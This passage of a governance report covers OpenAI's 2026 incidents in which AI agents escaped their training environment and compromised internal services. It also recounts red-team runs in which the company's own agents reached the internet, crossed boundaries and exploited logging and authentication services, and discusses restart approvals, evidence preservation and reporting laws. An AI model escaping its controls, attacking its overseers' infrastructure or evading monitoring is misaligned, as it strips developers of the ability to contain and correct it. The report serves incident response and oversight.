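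| Conditions for resuming | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour | Attacks on the defences by teams of agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Who approved | Not named | Not named |
| What stayed restricted | Some smaller experimental runs | Internet access during frontier training |

The "two-week pause" was therefore only part of the stop. On August 18 OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads paused and was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which makes sense because the results could inform decisions about everything else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place.

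The new requirements failed twenty-three days later, when a configuration error allowed the September escape. OpenAI had said in August that it had designed its controls so that a single compromised workload or service would not open a way out. Some of those controls were still being built at the time, and the monitoring caught the escape quickly, so the work done in August was not wasted. But the escape suggests that OpenAI had judged its network by its design without testing its behavior hard enough.

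The September review was more like a reactor's. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI gave teams of its own agents three goals: reach the live internet, cross a security boundary, or contact agents in other isolated environments. The agents achieved all three in some form. After July the company had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks*.

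OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which a stronger model might find. Approval to restart should therefore expire when a more capable model is run in the same environment.

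The pause has ended, but models in frontier training are still kept off the live internet and practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction from the pause until it has adequate safeguards, but it has not said publicly how it will decide when they are adequate. In November it still described offline training as the responsible approach, and it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

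When Anthropic's two models came back in June and July, it was public knowledge that the Commerce Department had lifted its order. OpenAI named no approver for its August restart, and press accounts of the October one name none either. OpenAI's September guidelines would improve on this. Under them, IT之家 reports, several senior managers, such as a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a run, and each should have a veto. Those in charge of the run should also be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

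It makes sense to let each reviewer veto a restart, though not a stop. A single reviewer with an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw would miss it half the time, while three such reviewers judging independently would all miss it one time in eight. The real figure for three is probably higher, because they all read the same document from the team that wants to continue.

Westover (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers under heavy pressure to continue will fall back on unprincipled judgements. The company would then carry on as before, with formal approval. The objection is strong against using safety cases to slow AI development in general, which is his subject. It is weaker when the question is whether agents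 can still get out after an escape, because a company can test that by attacking its own defences. It applies fully to any claim that the model would no longer try to get out.

### Evidence that has to survive the stop

Responders under pressure to restore a service may wipe the compromised machines and lose the record of what happened. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence. Staff would secure the logs, note which versions of the model and the test were in use, restrict access to the material, and record what the model did separately from their interpretation of it. This is one author's early proposal, but it is consistent with the reactor rules in place since 1983.

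In OpenAI's July investigation, records from the agents' message board pointed to a cause that nobody could have seen in the damaged server: agents facing apparently impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to succeed. The hacking evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198, about a fifth of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken. If the messages had disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the package store, it might have repaired the server again and missed this cause.

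Investigators can rerun a model under changed conditions only if they still have its weights, since logs record only what it did once. After the incident, for example, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the same evaluation. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Keeping a dangerous model is a risk, so OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A company can store one sealed copy and record its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then has to find the other copies. It also needs to know what the model produced, because that output may have been used to train or grade other models. OpenAI's September guidelines call for a way to trace these uses.

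A hasty restart can accidentally destroy evidence. New jobs may overwrite old logs, data held only in working memory is lost, and repairs make the original fault harder to reproduce. It is safer to disconnect the network, copy the memory and logs, stop the job, and only then rebuild. The logs should go to a system that the agents cannot reach.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred.

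If the deadlines ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the company would have had to report by August 4 in California and, had the law been in force, by July 23 in New York. OpenAI could have met either deadline, since it disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Its full technical account took until August 26, so a report within 72 hours has to be preliminary. As Xiyue advises, investigators should state in it how confident they are, what evidence is missing and where they disagree.

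SB 53 probably did not require a report. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The July agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the evaluation was meant to test hacking of the assigned software, not of OpenAI's own network. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents posed a far smaller risk.

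OpenAI promises in its governance framework to report "within the required deadlines" and makes a written retrospective optional. Both states' deadlines run from when a company recognises an incident, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report. If OpenAI had stopped at its first finding, that a service was compromised, neither deadline would have started to run.
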